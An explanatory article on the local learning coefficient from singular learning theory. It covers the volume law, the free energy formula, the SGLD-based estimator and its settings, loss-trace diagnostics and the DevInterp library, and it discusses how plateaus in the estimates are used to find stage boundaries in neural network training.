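# Using local learning coefficient estimates to find stage boundaries in neural network training

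## What a local learning coefficient is and why it might mark stages of training

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a neural network's weights can vary near their current values before the network's error rises. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have estimated the LLC at successive points in training runs, and some interpret flat stretches of the resulting curve as boundaries between stages of a network's development.

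A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest network discussed below has eighteen weights, and the largest systems have trillions. Training looks for weights that make a quantity called the loss small. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, averaged over many texts. The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small random batch of examples, works out which way to nudge each weight to lower the loss on that batch, nudges the weights, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss can be pictured as height above a space with one axis per weight. Researchers call this surface the loss landscape, and training moves across it, mostly downhill. During training, the program saves copies of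 the weights. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the copies from one run form a checkpoint series.

A long training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, and anyone who wants to know how the network came to behave as it does has to choose which ones to study. For example, they might ask whether a behaviour that appeared midway through the run is still produced by the same internal mechanism at the end. Two hundred checkpoints give 19,900 pairs to compare, and a careful comparison of even one pair involves training probes (small classifiers that predict a property from the network's internal activations), extracting features and tracing circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, calls this kind of work developmental interpretability. One of its questions is which stages come before a given mechanism forms.

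The loss curve is a poor guide to the checkpoints because the loss is a single average, and two networks with the same loss can work differently inside. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a network that learns addition modulo a fixed number. The network fits its training examples early, but it starts to get new examples right much later and abruptly, when the training loss is already low. The LLC might reflect changes inside the network during periods like this, when the training loss is already low.

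### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Many weight settings of one network compute the same function. For example, if a column of one weight matrix is all zeros, the matching row of the preceding matrix has no effect on the output, so its entries can take any value. Degeneracy is the extent to which weights near a given setting can change without changing the loss. Singular learning theory measures degeneracy by volume.

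Take a setting $w^*$ at the bottom of a dip in the loss landscape (a local minimum) and draw a small ball around it in which no point lies lower. The loss here is the population loss, the average over the whole distribution that the data come from and not just over the examples in the training set. Now allow a small excess loss $\varepsilon$ and ask how much of the ball has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the bottom. Call that volume $V(\varepsilon)$. It shrinks as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and Watanabe found the general law by which it does so. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the law to the neighbourhood of a single setting:

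$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, a positive rational number at any minimum where the loss is not completely flat. The whole number $m$, the local multiplicity, determines a logarithmic factor that changes much more slowly than the power of $\varepsilon$. When $m = 1$, this factor disappears and the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. The constant $c$ depends on the details of the loss landscape.

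With one weight and loss $w^2$, the excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. That interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC, which is the exponent of $\varepsilon$, is 1/2. With $d$ weights and loss $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the low-loss region is a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so the LLC is $d/2$, or one half for each quadratic direction.

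If we add a weight that has no effect on the loss, the low-loss region extends along that axis as far as the surrounding ball allows, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The new direction therefore multiplies the volume by a fixed length and contributes 0 to the exponent. A direction in which the loss rises as $w^4$ falls between these two cases. Its allowed range is $\pm\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so it contributes 1/4. The network uses this weight, but small changes to it raise the loss very little. The table shows the cases for two values of $\varepsilon$, the second ten thousand times smaller than the first.

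| Loss in one weight | Allowed range, ε = 0.0001 | Allowed range, ε = 0.00000001 | Contribution to the LLC | Second derivative at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | ±0.01 | ±0.0001 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100w^2$ | ±0.001 | ±0.00001 | 1/2 | 200 |
| $w^4$ | ±0.1 | ±0.01 | 1/4 | 0 |
| constant | whole ball | whole ball | 0 | 0 |

Making the bowl a hundred times steeper doesn't change the LLC. The allowed range in the second row is ten times narrower than in the first at every $\varepsilon$, so the difference affects only the constant $c$, not the exponent. This is desirable because changing a weight's units can change the steepness without changing the network. For example, writing $w = 10u$ turns the loss $w^2$ into $100u^2$. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that the LLC stays the same under any smooth and invertible change of coordinates near the minimum.

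The last column shows why the Hessian, the standard tool for describing a minimum, misses part of this. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and researchers commonly summarise it by its largest eigenvalues, its trace or its rank. The eigenvalues and trace measure steepness, so they separate the first two rows of the table, which the LLC treats alike. The rank counts the directions with nonzero curvature. It cannot separate the last two rows, because the second derivative of $w^4$ at zero is zero, as it is for a constant. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the Hessian in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and on one of their training runs Hessian statistics missed most of the boundaries that showed up in the LLC.

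In a real network the contributions from different directions don't simply add up, because weights in successive layers multiply each other. Lau and colleagues give the example of two weights with loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$. Adding a quadratic and a quartic contribution would give 3/4, but the LLC is 1/4. The loss is zero for any $w_1$ when $w_2$ is zero, and the low-loss strip with $w_2$ between $\pm\varepsilon^{1/4}$ has an area proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The loss $a^2b^2$ is the simplest case where the volume formula includes a logarithm. Its zero-loss set is two crossing lines, its exponent is 1/2, and its multiplicity is 2.

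The LLC can also be understood in terms of information. Halving the allowed excess loss divides the low-loss volume by about $2^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC. The LLC is therefore roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve the excess loss. At an LLC of 10, a halving leaves about a thousandth of the volume. A lower LLC means a more degenerate solution that takes less information to specify, so papers describe the LLC sometimes as a measure of degeneracy and sometimes as a measure of complexity. The LLC also depends on the data, since a weight that doesn't affect the loss on one distribution of inputs may affect it on another.

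Researchers cannot measure $V(\varepsilon)$ directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so they plot an estimate of the LLC. They get this estimate from a sampler that takes noisy steps around a checkpoint and records how far the loss rises.

### A formula that trades loss against degeneracy

A theorem about Bayesian learning gives the reason to expect that the local learning coefficient might mark stages of training. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts from a distribution called the prior, and after $n$ examples it multiplies the prior probability of each setting $w$ by $\exp(-nL_n(w))$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss of $w$ on those examples. Rescaling these products to sum to one gives the posterior. Researchers who describe Bayesian inference as a learning process, as in *Stagewise Reinforcement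 Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), mean the way the posterior changes as $n$ grows.

How much of the posterior lies near a particular minimum $w^*$ depends on the free energy of its neighbourhood, $F_n$, which is minus the logarithm of the total probability there before rescaling. The lower the free energy, the larger the share. Watanabe's free energy formula gives its size for large $n$:

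$$F_n \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

The logarithm is natural, and the omitted terms grow no faster than $\log\log n$. The first term is the loss at the minimum multiplied by the amount of data. The second follows from the volume law by a rough argument. A setting whose excess loss is well above $1/n$ ends up with far less probability than $w^*$, so the settings that matter are those whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. Their volume is about $(1/n)^{\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$. In the classical case, where every direction is quadratic, each weight adds $\frac{1}{2}\log n$, a penalty that statisticians have long used to compare models of different sizes. In the singular case, only the directions that the loss constrains add to the penalty.

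Since the first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only as its logarithm, the balance between two solutions can tip as data accumulate. Take a solution A and a solution B. The loss of B is lower by 0.01, and its LLC is higher by 10. The difference in free energy is

$$F_n(A) - F_n(B) \approx 0.01\,n - 10 \log n,$$

which reaches zero when $n = 1000 \log n$, at about 9,100 examples. (The equation has a second solution just above $n = 1$, far too small for the formula to mean anything.) With 5,000 examples the difference is about −35, and the posterior prefers A by odds of around $10^{15}$ to one, even though A fits the data worse. With 15,000 examples it is about +54 and A has practically vanished. The changeover is quick: between roughly 8,600 and 9,640 examples the odds go from a hundred to one for A to a hundred to one for B. The omitted terms can move the date. A constant advantage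 of 5 for A would postpone the crossing by about 560 examples.

When two solutions have the same loss, only the second term remains, so the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, and favours it more strongly as $n$ grows. Wang and Murfet (2026) write the comparison as log odds and draw this conclusion in *Patterning*.

The formula describes large $n$, and it may not hold at the sizes where a switch happens. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six input numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the six. Twelve of its eighteen weights form six arrows in a plane, one per input, and the other six are offsets called biases. Good solutions arrange the arrows as regular polygons. In the pentagon solution, five arrows form the polygon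 and the sixth is idle, giving an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.06874. In the hexagon solution, all six arrows form the polygon, giving an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The LLCs differ by 1.5 because the idle arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary within limits without changing the loss, while in the hexagon all three are fixed and each adds one half to the LLC.

The formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues then drew samples from the actual posterior at many values of $n$, sorted them by polygon, and found the switch between 600 and 700. Below 400 examples the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into the match between the formula and the samples there. The result shows the predicted switch happening at a modest $n$ in one toy network where the LLCs came from theory, but it does not show that the approximation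 holds elsewhere.

### Flat stretches as boundaries

If a training run behaves like the posterior, it stays near one solution for a while, then moves to another with a lower loss and a higher LLC. A plot of the LLC against training time would be level at first, climb during the move and level off again. Hoogland and colleagues based their method on this picture. They expected larger networks to change more gradually, with only brief pauses, so they looked for plateaus, where the slope of the LLC curve is zero or nearly zero. They treat each plateau as a stage boundary. The stretch between two boundaries, where the LLC estimate rises or falls, is a transition.

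Stage boundaries are plateaus where little changes in the network, although the name can suggest the opposite. On this theory, the network has finished one reorganisation and not yet started the next. Comparing checkpoints from neighbouring plateaus should therefore catch what changed in between, which is useful when there are 19,900 possible pairs of checkpoints to choose from.

The formula explains rises in the LLC much better than falls. If solution B had both a lower loss and a lower LLC than A, it would have the lower free energy at every $n$, up to the small omitted terms, so the preferred solution would never switch from A to B. The standard explanation therefore predicts only increases in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless found transitions in which the estimate fell while the loss kept improving slightly. They point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also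 lower the free energy, which makes the direction of the change unsurprising, but they call a full theoretical account an open problem.

Hoogland and colleagues have a second motive for linking degeneracy to stages, which does not depend on Bayesian statistics. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems have long known that the degenerate points of a landscape can organise the motion on it into stages, and biologists have used this idea to describe how cells develop. SGD is noisy motion on a landscape, so it is plausible that degeneracy and stages go together in training too. However, this argument provides no counterpart to the free energy formula, and it usually concerns degeneracy at the boundary itself, whereas Hoogland and colleagues study how degeneracy changes across a stage.

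### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theorem describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples $n$ grows, but the LLC curve is plotted over steps of gradient descent, and no result converts a step count into an $n$. The two processes also move differently. The posterior is spread over the whole parameter space from the start, so probability can shift between distant regions without passing through the space between them. SGD moves a single point, which must cross that space. Levine states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to SGD.

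In the small network of arrows, the switch from pentagon to hexagon is clear in the posterior but never appeared in the SGD runs of Chen and colleagues, though they allow that it might occur with low probability. They write that changes in the posterior and changes in training need not be related, since a barrier of high loss can separate two solutions that the posterior switches between easily. They propose a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever SGD passes from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some $n$. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two. Finding stage boundaries with the LLC depends on this link, because we would have no reason to expect the LLC to register a change in training that had no counterpart in the posterior. Switches in the posterior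 that training never makes do not harm the method.

The usual argument that SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling starts from the noise in its gradients. Each small batch gives a slightly wrong direction, and with small steps and small batches the resulting motion resembles Langevin dynamics, a random motion that visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. This posterior is "tempered", meaning it is flattened by a temperature that rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a derivation along these lines, which requires treating the gradient noise as equally strong in every direction. An idle weight breaks that assumption because no example's loss depends on it. The batches therefore produce no noise along its axis, and plain SGD does not wander there, while a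 true Langevin sampler would.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the long-run behaviour of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. They find that, under reasonable settings, the distribution SGD settles into locally is effectively a tempered posterior corrected for how accessible each region is. This result covers the late phase of training and applies only if SGD settles at all. A method for finding stages also needs an account of the early and middle phases.

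Accessibility also limits what we can conclude from *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026). The paper develops a Bayesian theory of how a copying mechanism emerges in attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text. Noiseless gradient training can get stuck in a poor local minimum, whereas a Bayesian sampler with any amount of noise eventually escapes. The theory agreed with the trained networks, but the training procedure had filtered out the runs that got stuck.

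*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) reports growing empirical evidence that SGD tends to find more degenerate solutions, and that moving towards them at similar loss is associated with better performance on new data. In the most direct test, Wang and Murfet trained networks to classify strings of brackets in a setting where two different algorithms both fit the training data perfectly. They then changed the mix of training examples to raise the LLC of one algorithm, which should make a Bayesian learner less likely to choose it. The proportion of SGD-trained networks that ended up with each algorithm shifted as predicted. They still describe the match between SGD and the Bayesian posterior as a hypothesis, not a theorem.

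Another difficulty is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum, and weights in the middle of training are rarely at one. In linear networks, the best-understood models of stagewise learning, the loss plateaus near saddles, which are flat points from which the loss can still decrease in some direction. The set of weights near a saddle whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the saddle's includes everything downhill, so its volume does not shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, and the exponent that defines the LLC does not exist. Levine lists fixing this as an open problem and suggests counting only the weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below. The estimator still returns a number at any checkpoint, minimum or not. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training as long as they kept the sampler close enough to the checkpoint, but they say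 it is unknown why this works.

Recent work estimates the LLC without assuming that SGD samples from a posterior. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defines a separate Bayesian model for each checkpoint, with a bell-shaped prior centred on the checkpoint's weights, and analyses only that neighbourhood. Each LLC estimate is then a measurement of one checkpoint. Interpreting a plateau in the estimates as the end of a stage still requires the assumption about SGD, and support for that interpretation is so far mostly experimental.

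## Estimating the coefficient at each checkpoint

The usual estimator comes from Lau and colleagues. A program starts at the checkpoint's weights $w^*$, takes many small random steps around them and records the loss at each step. The LLC estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\overline{L} - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where $\overline{L}$ is the average of the recorded losses, $L_n(w^*)$ is the loss at the checkpoint, and $n\beta$ is a number that the researcher chooses, the effective sample size. For example, Hoogland and colleagues sampled with batches of 100 pieces of text and set $n\beta$ to $100/\ln 100$, about 21.7. If the average loss along the way is 0.5 higher than the loss at the checkpoint, the estimate is 21.7 × 0.5, or about 10.9. A more degenerate checkpoint has more low-loss weights around it, so the random steps raise the loss less and the estimate is lower.

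The steps follow a rule that makes the program visit each setting $w$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\, L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term gives more probability to weights with a low loss, and its effect grows with $n\beta$. The second term gives more probability to weights close to the checkpoint, and its effect grows with the localisation strength $\gamma$. The resulting distribution is a tempered Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior centred on the checkpoint.

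The rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$, gives the exponent of a volume, as a derivation that leaves out the second term shows. The volume of weights with an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, so the volume with an excess loss very close to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler visits each point in that volume with a probability density proportional to $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The excess loss therefore has a density proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. Its average is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. With one weight and loss $w^2$, the average excess loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value. In real networks the volume follows the power law only approximately at any finite $\varepsilon$, so the estimate is also approximate.

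Lau and colleagues derived the formula differently, by solving the free energy formula for $\lambda$, which requires computing the free energy. Watanabe had shown that an average of the loss over a posterior with $\beta = 1/\ln n$ matches the free energy in its leading terms. Substituting that average gives the estimator, with $n\beta = n/\ln n$. Watanabe's theorem applies to sampling within a bounded region around the minimum, while the practical estimator only uses $\gamma$ to pull the sampler back. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the result is the same for suitable $\gamma$. Their experiments support this, but Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that the theorem's conditions do not cover the practical estimator because of this pull.

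### One step of the sampler

The rule for the steps is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\tfrac{\eta}{2}\, n\beta\, \nabla L_m(w) \;+\; \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\gamma\,(w^*-w) \;+\; \mathcal{N}(0,\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. (Most papers write the step size as $\varepsilon$, which here stands for the excess loss.) $L_m$ is the loss on a random batch of $m$ examples and $\nabla L_m$ is its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The first term moves the weights downhill, just as a training step does. The second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and harder the further they have strayed. The third adds an independent random number to every weight, with variance $\eta$. Without the noise the sampler would simply continue training the network, and without the gradient it would wander regardless of the loss. One run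 of the sampler from a checkpoint is a chain.

A sampler step takes about as much computation as a training step because each needs one gradient. Lau and colleagues avoid a separate loss evaluation by reusing the batch loss already computed for the gradient. The batch loss is a noisy estimate of the full-dataset loss, but its errors average out over the chain.

Lau and colleagues give the correct update for anyone writing their own sampler. Hoogland and colleagues print it with both signs reversed and the pull toward the checkpoint halved, as do Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Code that followed this version would increase the loss and move away from the checkpoint.

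### Choosing the settings

Watanabe's result supports setting the effective sample size $n\beta$ to $n/\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset. For a million examples, that is about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found this awkward because a large $n\beta$ makes the gradient term large and forces a small step size. The gradient then outweighs the injected noise, and the sampler needs larger batches and longer chains to explore properly. They instead used $m/\ln m$, where $m$ is the batch size, which gives the 21.7 above.

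The choice of $n\beta$ affects what the estimate measures. Typical samples have an excess loss of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so a small $n\beta$ measures degeneracy at a coarse scale. For example, if a model has one weight and loss $w^4 + 0.01w^2$, the quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so the true LLC is 1/2. Sampling at $n\beta = 21.7$ gives 0.26 because most samples fall where the quartic term dominates, while sampling at $n\beta = 72{,}000$ gives 0.44. Estimates made with different values of $n\beta$ are therefore not comparable, even for the same checkpoint.

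Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not get far enough from the checkpoint and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the arithmetic becomes unstable and the estimate is too high, or the program returns NaN ("not a number"). Larger networks need smaller steps. In their tests on simple linear networks, Lau and colleagues used a step size of $5\times10^{-7}$ for about a thousand weights and $2\times10^{-8}$ for a hundred million, and lengthened the chains from 10,000 steps to 50,000 to compensate.

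There are two ways to find a good step size. Lau and colleagues borrow a check from an older sampler, which calculates a probability of accepting each step and rejects steps spoiled by numerical error. They calculate this probability for, say, one step in twenty, without rejecting any, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. If the average is lower, there is too much numerical error and the step should be smaller, and if it is higher, a larger step would save time. (Their paper states these two directions the wrong way round.) Carroll and colleagues instead run the estimator over a grid of step sizes and look for the range in which the estimate stops depending on the step size. Within that range they choose the largest $n\beta$, to stay as close as possible to Watanabe's value, and then the largest step size, so that the chains can be short.

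**Localisation strength.** If $\gamma$ is too small, the chain can leave for a different, better solution, and if it is too large, the chain can't explore. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest value that prevents escapes. Lau and colleagues suggest 1 to 10 for troublesome cases and warn that a much larger value can overwhelm the gradient.

How much damage a strong pull does is easy to calculate for one weight with loss $aw^2$, whose true contribution to the LLC is 1/2. With the pull, the sampler's answer is

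$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\gamma/(2a\,n\beta)}.$$

At $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, a weight with steepness $a = 2.3$ contributes 1/4 to the estimate, and one with $a = 0.1$ contributes 0.02. At $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the weight with $a = 0.1$ contributes almost exactly 1/2. A large $\gamma$ therefore makes the estimate depend on steepness, although the true LLC does not. This is a reason to distrust the absolute size of estimates made with a large $\gamma$, and to compare them only with others made the same way.

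**Number and length of chains.** Averaging several independent chains reduces the noise of a single one, and the spread between them indicates how reliable the average is. Each chain must also be long enough for the loss to rise from its starting value and level off. How long that takes depends on the other settings. If a weight has no effect on the loss, only the pull toward the checkpoint, set by $\gamma$, limits how far it moves. With $\gamma = 100$ and a step size of 0.001, the weight settles within about 20 steps into a range of roughly ±0.1. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and a step size of 0.00005, settling would take millions of steps. In 4,000 steps the weight moves about 0.45, so the length of the chain limits how far it gets and $\gamma$ hardly matters.

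**Burn-in.** A chain starts at the checkpoint, where the loss is usually lower than at nearby points. The first samples are therefore too low and would lower the estimate, so researchers normally discard them. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90 per cent of each chain, Carroll and colleagues the first 2,500 of 4,000 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues, for a small regression model, the first 1,000 of 5,000.

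The estimate seems to be least sensitive to the choice of batch and data. Hoogland and colleagues tried several batch sizes and found that they made a negligible difference. It also didn't matter whether they computed the loss on the batch that supplied the gradient or on a fresh one. The size of the dataset that supplied the batches stopped mattering beyond a certain point. In a test on a small network, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD, using batches of 32, with a sampler that used the whole dataset at every step and corrected its own numerical errors. The two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD needed far less computation. If the training loss includes a penalty on large weights, Lau and colleagues leave it out when they sample, so that the estimate describes the loss on the data alone.

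### Keeping the settings fixed along a training run

Since the estimate depends on all of these choices, changing the settings halfway through a checkpoint series could produce a step in the curve that doesn't reflect any change in the network. Lau and colleagues therefore calibrate once and use the same settings for every checkpoint in a set of experiments, although these settings fit some checkpoints better than others.

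The final checkpoint is the natural place to calibrate, because training has settled there and the weights are most likely to be near a minimum. Settings that work there can still fail at earlier checkpoints, where the landscape is more complex and chains can diverge. Hoogland and colleagues ran their grid of settings on final checkpoints and then tested the chosen values on a subset of earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues instead calibrated on several checkpoints from each of several training runs. To limit computation during the sweep, they used chains of 1,500 steps, with the first 500 as burn-in, and ran longer chains only for the final estimates. They call their choice a compromise and accept that the chains at some checkpoints may not have fully converged.

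Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so every checkpoint gets the same sequence of noise and, if the batch size is constant, the same sequence of batches. The random draws then shift neighbouring estimates by similar amounts, and the shift largely cancels when the estimates are compared. They got the same overall shape with and without a common seed. The common seed made the curve smoother, but the difference was barely noticeable except near the end of training. A smooth curve made this way may still be inaccurate, because all the estimates may share the same error. Repeating all the estimates with a second seed would reveal at least the part of the error that comes from the random draws.

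### Reading a loss trace

The best way to catch bad settings is to check the loss trace, a plot of the loss along each chain. In a healthy trace, the loss climbs from the checkpoint's loss and then fluctuates around a constant value, which is about the same for every chain. Hoogland and colleagues overlay the LLC estimate that the chain would give if it stopped at each step, and this curve should flatten too.

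When the gradient term is too large, the trace rises sharply or shows tall spikes, and the running estimate blows up too. A smaller step size usually fixes this. A smaller $n\beta$ also helps, but it changes the scale of the measurement.

When the step size is too small, the trace is still rising when the chain ends. This failure is easier to overlook because the curve is smooth and the estimate looks reasonable. Lau and colleagues stress that the trace must be flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. A longer chain or a larger step can fix this.

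When the pull is too weak, the trace may level off and then drop because the chain has moved to a better solution, and its samples no longer describe the checkpoint. If the average loss falls below the starting loss, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. At $n\beta = 21.7$, for example, an average 0.1 below the start gives −2.2. This is a particular risk early in training, when the loss can still fall in many directions and the sampler's gradient term continues the descent.

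A stronger pull, a smaller step size or a shorter chain can prevent escapes, but each also reduces exploration. If problems persist, Lau and colleagues advise keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size gradually, and lengthening the chain until the trace levels off again. In their image-classification experiments, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and report that these were too rare to change the curves. Removing failed estimates is reasonable when they are scattered. If they cluster around a few neighbouring checkpoints, removing them leaves a gap in the curve, and those checkpoints need new settings.

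Statistics can supplement visual inspection of the traces, but interpreting them takes some judgement. Carroll and colleagues tried the Geweke diagnostic, a standard test that compares the average of the first 10 per cent of the samples after burn-in with the average of the last half. By this test, most of their chains were far from converged. They concluded that the test reacts to tiny trends when the samples lie close together, and used the percentage difference between the two averages instead. This was below 1 per cent for 16 of the 25 checkpoints they examined and below 2 per cent for 22. The exceptions also had traces that looked unconverged. They also used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value below 1.1 or 1.2 usually counts as converged.

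A flat trace is necessary for a reliable estimate but not sufficient, because a chain under a very strong pull levels off quickly even though it has explored very little. The sweep over settings is therefore needed as well as the traces.

### A sampler with a separate step for each weight

Plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight, although the loss may be thousands of times steeper along one weight than along another. The steepest directions limit the step size, so the chain moves slowly along the flat ones. Lau and colleagues encountered this problem when they rescaled two neighbouring layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The rescaling did not change what the network computed, but plain SGLD would have needed prohibitively small steps. They had to set a step size by hand for each group of weights, and the LLC estimate then stayed constant across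 the rescalings.

RMSProp, an older training method, makes this adjustment automatically. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. The RMSProp version of SGLD scales the injected noise to match. This rescaling is called preconditioning.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks whose true LLC can be calculated mathematically, and recommend this one. Its main advantage is that it gave accurate results over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was right on average, a sizeable share of its estimates diverged.

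The RMSProp version's other advantage is that its failures are easy to spot. Above a certain step size, its loss traces suddenly show large spikes, and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum, half the number of weights, by orders of magnitude. Hitchcock and Hoogland welcome this because most networks have no known LLC to compare against, so users need another sign that the settings are wrong. A similar sampler based on Adam, another common training method, was about as accurate, but its quality declined gradually, with no obvious sign in its traces.

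When the weights of individual attention heads in a four-layer language model were sampled at successive checkpoints, the RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves and plain SGLD did not. With too large a step, the RMSProp version returned NaN, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. The wrong number is much worse in a study of stage boundaries, because it can create a false plateau or hide a real one.

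Researchers have started to use the preconditioned sampler for language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), for example, keeps the estimator of Lau and colleagues and replaces only the sampling rule. Most of the curves of the LLC over training cited in this field, including those of Hoogland and colleagues, came from plain SGLD.

### Software

The main public tool is *DevInterp*, a Python library that van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) released. The user passes it a trained model and a data loader, which supplies batches, and it runs the chains and returns the average estimate. In version 1.2.0, the function `default_nbeta` calculates $n\beta$ from the data loader. The introductory example leaves the step size, $\gamma$ and the chain lengths to the user, and the library's makers point to notebooks on calibration and diagnostics instead of recommending values.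 They call LLC estimation "more of an art than a science" and expect users to spend some time getting it to work. The library's documentation (*devinterp package*, from Timaeus, the research organisation that created the library) describes `EpsilonBetaAnalyzer`, which runs and plots a sweep over step size and inverse temperature $\beta$. This automates the kind of search that Carroll and colleagues carried out.

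### Published settings and what they cost

The table shows three sets of values that researchers have used on transformers. One transformer is a language model with about 3 million weights. The other two are regression models, with about 50,000 and 2.65 million weights, that learn to fit a line through examples in their input.

| Setting | Hoogland and colleagues, language model | Hoogland and colleagues, regression model | Carroll and colleagues, regression model |
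|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| $n\beta$ | 21.7 | about 67 | 30 |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| $\gamma$ | 100 (or 200) | about 67 | 0.01 |
| Chains × steps | 20 × 200 | 10 × 5,000 | 8 × 4,000 |
| Burn-in steps | none reported | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Cost per training run | about 200 A100 GPU-hours | up to 72 CPU-hours | about 1 TPU-hour |

Some of these values are uncertain. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues give $\gamma$ as 100 in their text and 200 in a table. The lower value is more likely, because Lau and colleagues used 100, with the same step size and chains, on a model of the same design. For a smaller, one-layer language model, the text implies 20 chains and the table lists 6. The two values of 67 come from dividing the reported $\eta n\beta/2$ and $\eta\gamma/2$, both 0.01, by half the step size. Hoogland and colleagues define $\eta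 n\beta/2$ inconsistently, so the 67 for $n\beta$ holds only if the definition in their tuning guide is right. That 67 is less than half of the 148 that their rule $m/\ln m$ would give for batches of 1,024. Anyone reproducing the curves should check the released code first.

Sampling takes a lot of compute relative to training, though the absolute amount seems modest for models this small. Sampling the language model takes 20 × 200 = 4,000 steps at each checkpoint. Lau and colleagues trained their model of the same design for 50,000 steps, so sampling a dozen checkpoints takes about as many steps as the whole training run, and sampling two hundred takes sixteen times as many. In Carroll and colleagues' settings, a single checkpoint takes 32,000 steps, about a fifth of the 150,000 in the training run. The ratio was lower in one of Lau and colleagues' experiments on an image classifier, where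 they ran a chain of 3,000 steps every 1,000 training steps, or three sampler steps for every training step, though with batches four times as large.

The easiest way to reduce compute is to run fewer chains. Hoogland and colleagues did this when they repeated the language-model experiment with other training runs, and compute fell to about 2 TPU-hours per run. The exact saving from the earlier 200 GPU-hours is unclear because TPUs and GPUs are different chips. Fewer chains make each estimate noisier, but the shared random seed removes much of that noise from comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints.

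## How accurate the estimates are

A healthy loss trace shows that a chain has settled, but its estimate may still be far from the true LLC. The direct test is to run the estimator on a network whose LLC is known exactly. Few such networks exist, because the only general method for calculating the LLC exactly, resolution of singularities, is intractable for most models. Deep linear networks are the most useful exceptions.

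### Networks with a known LLC

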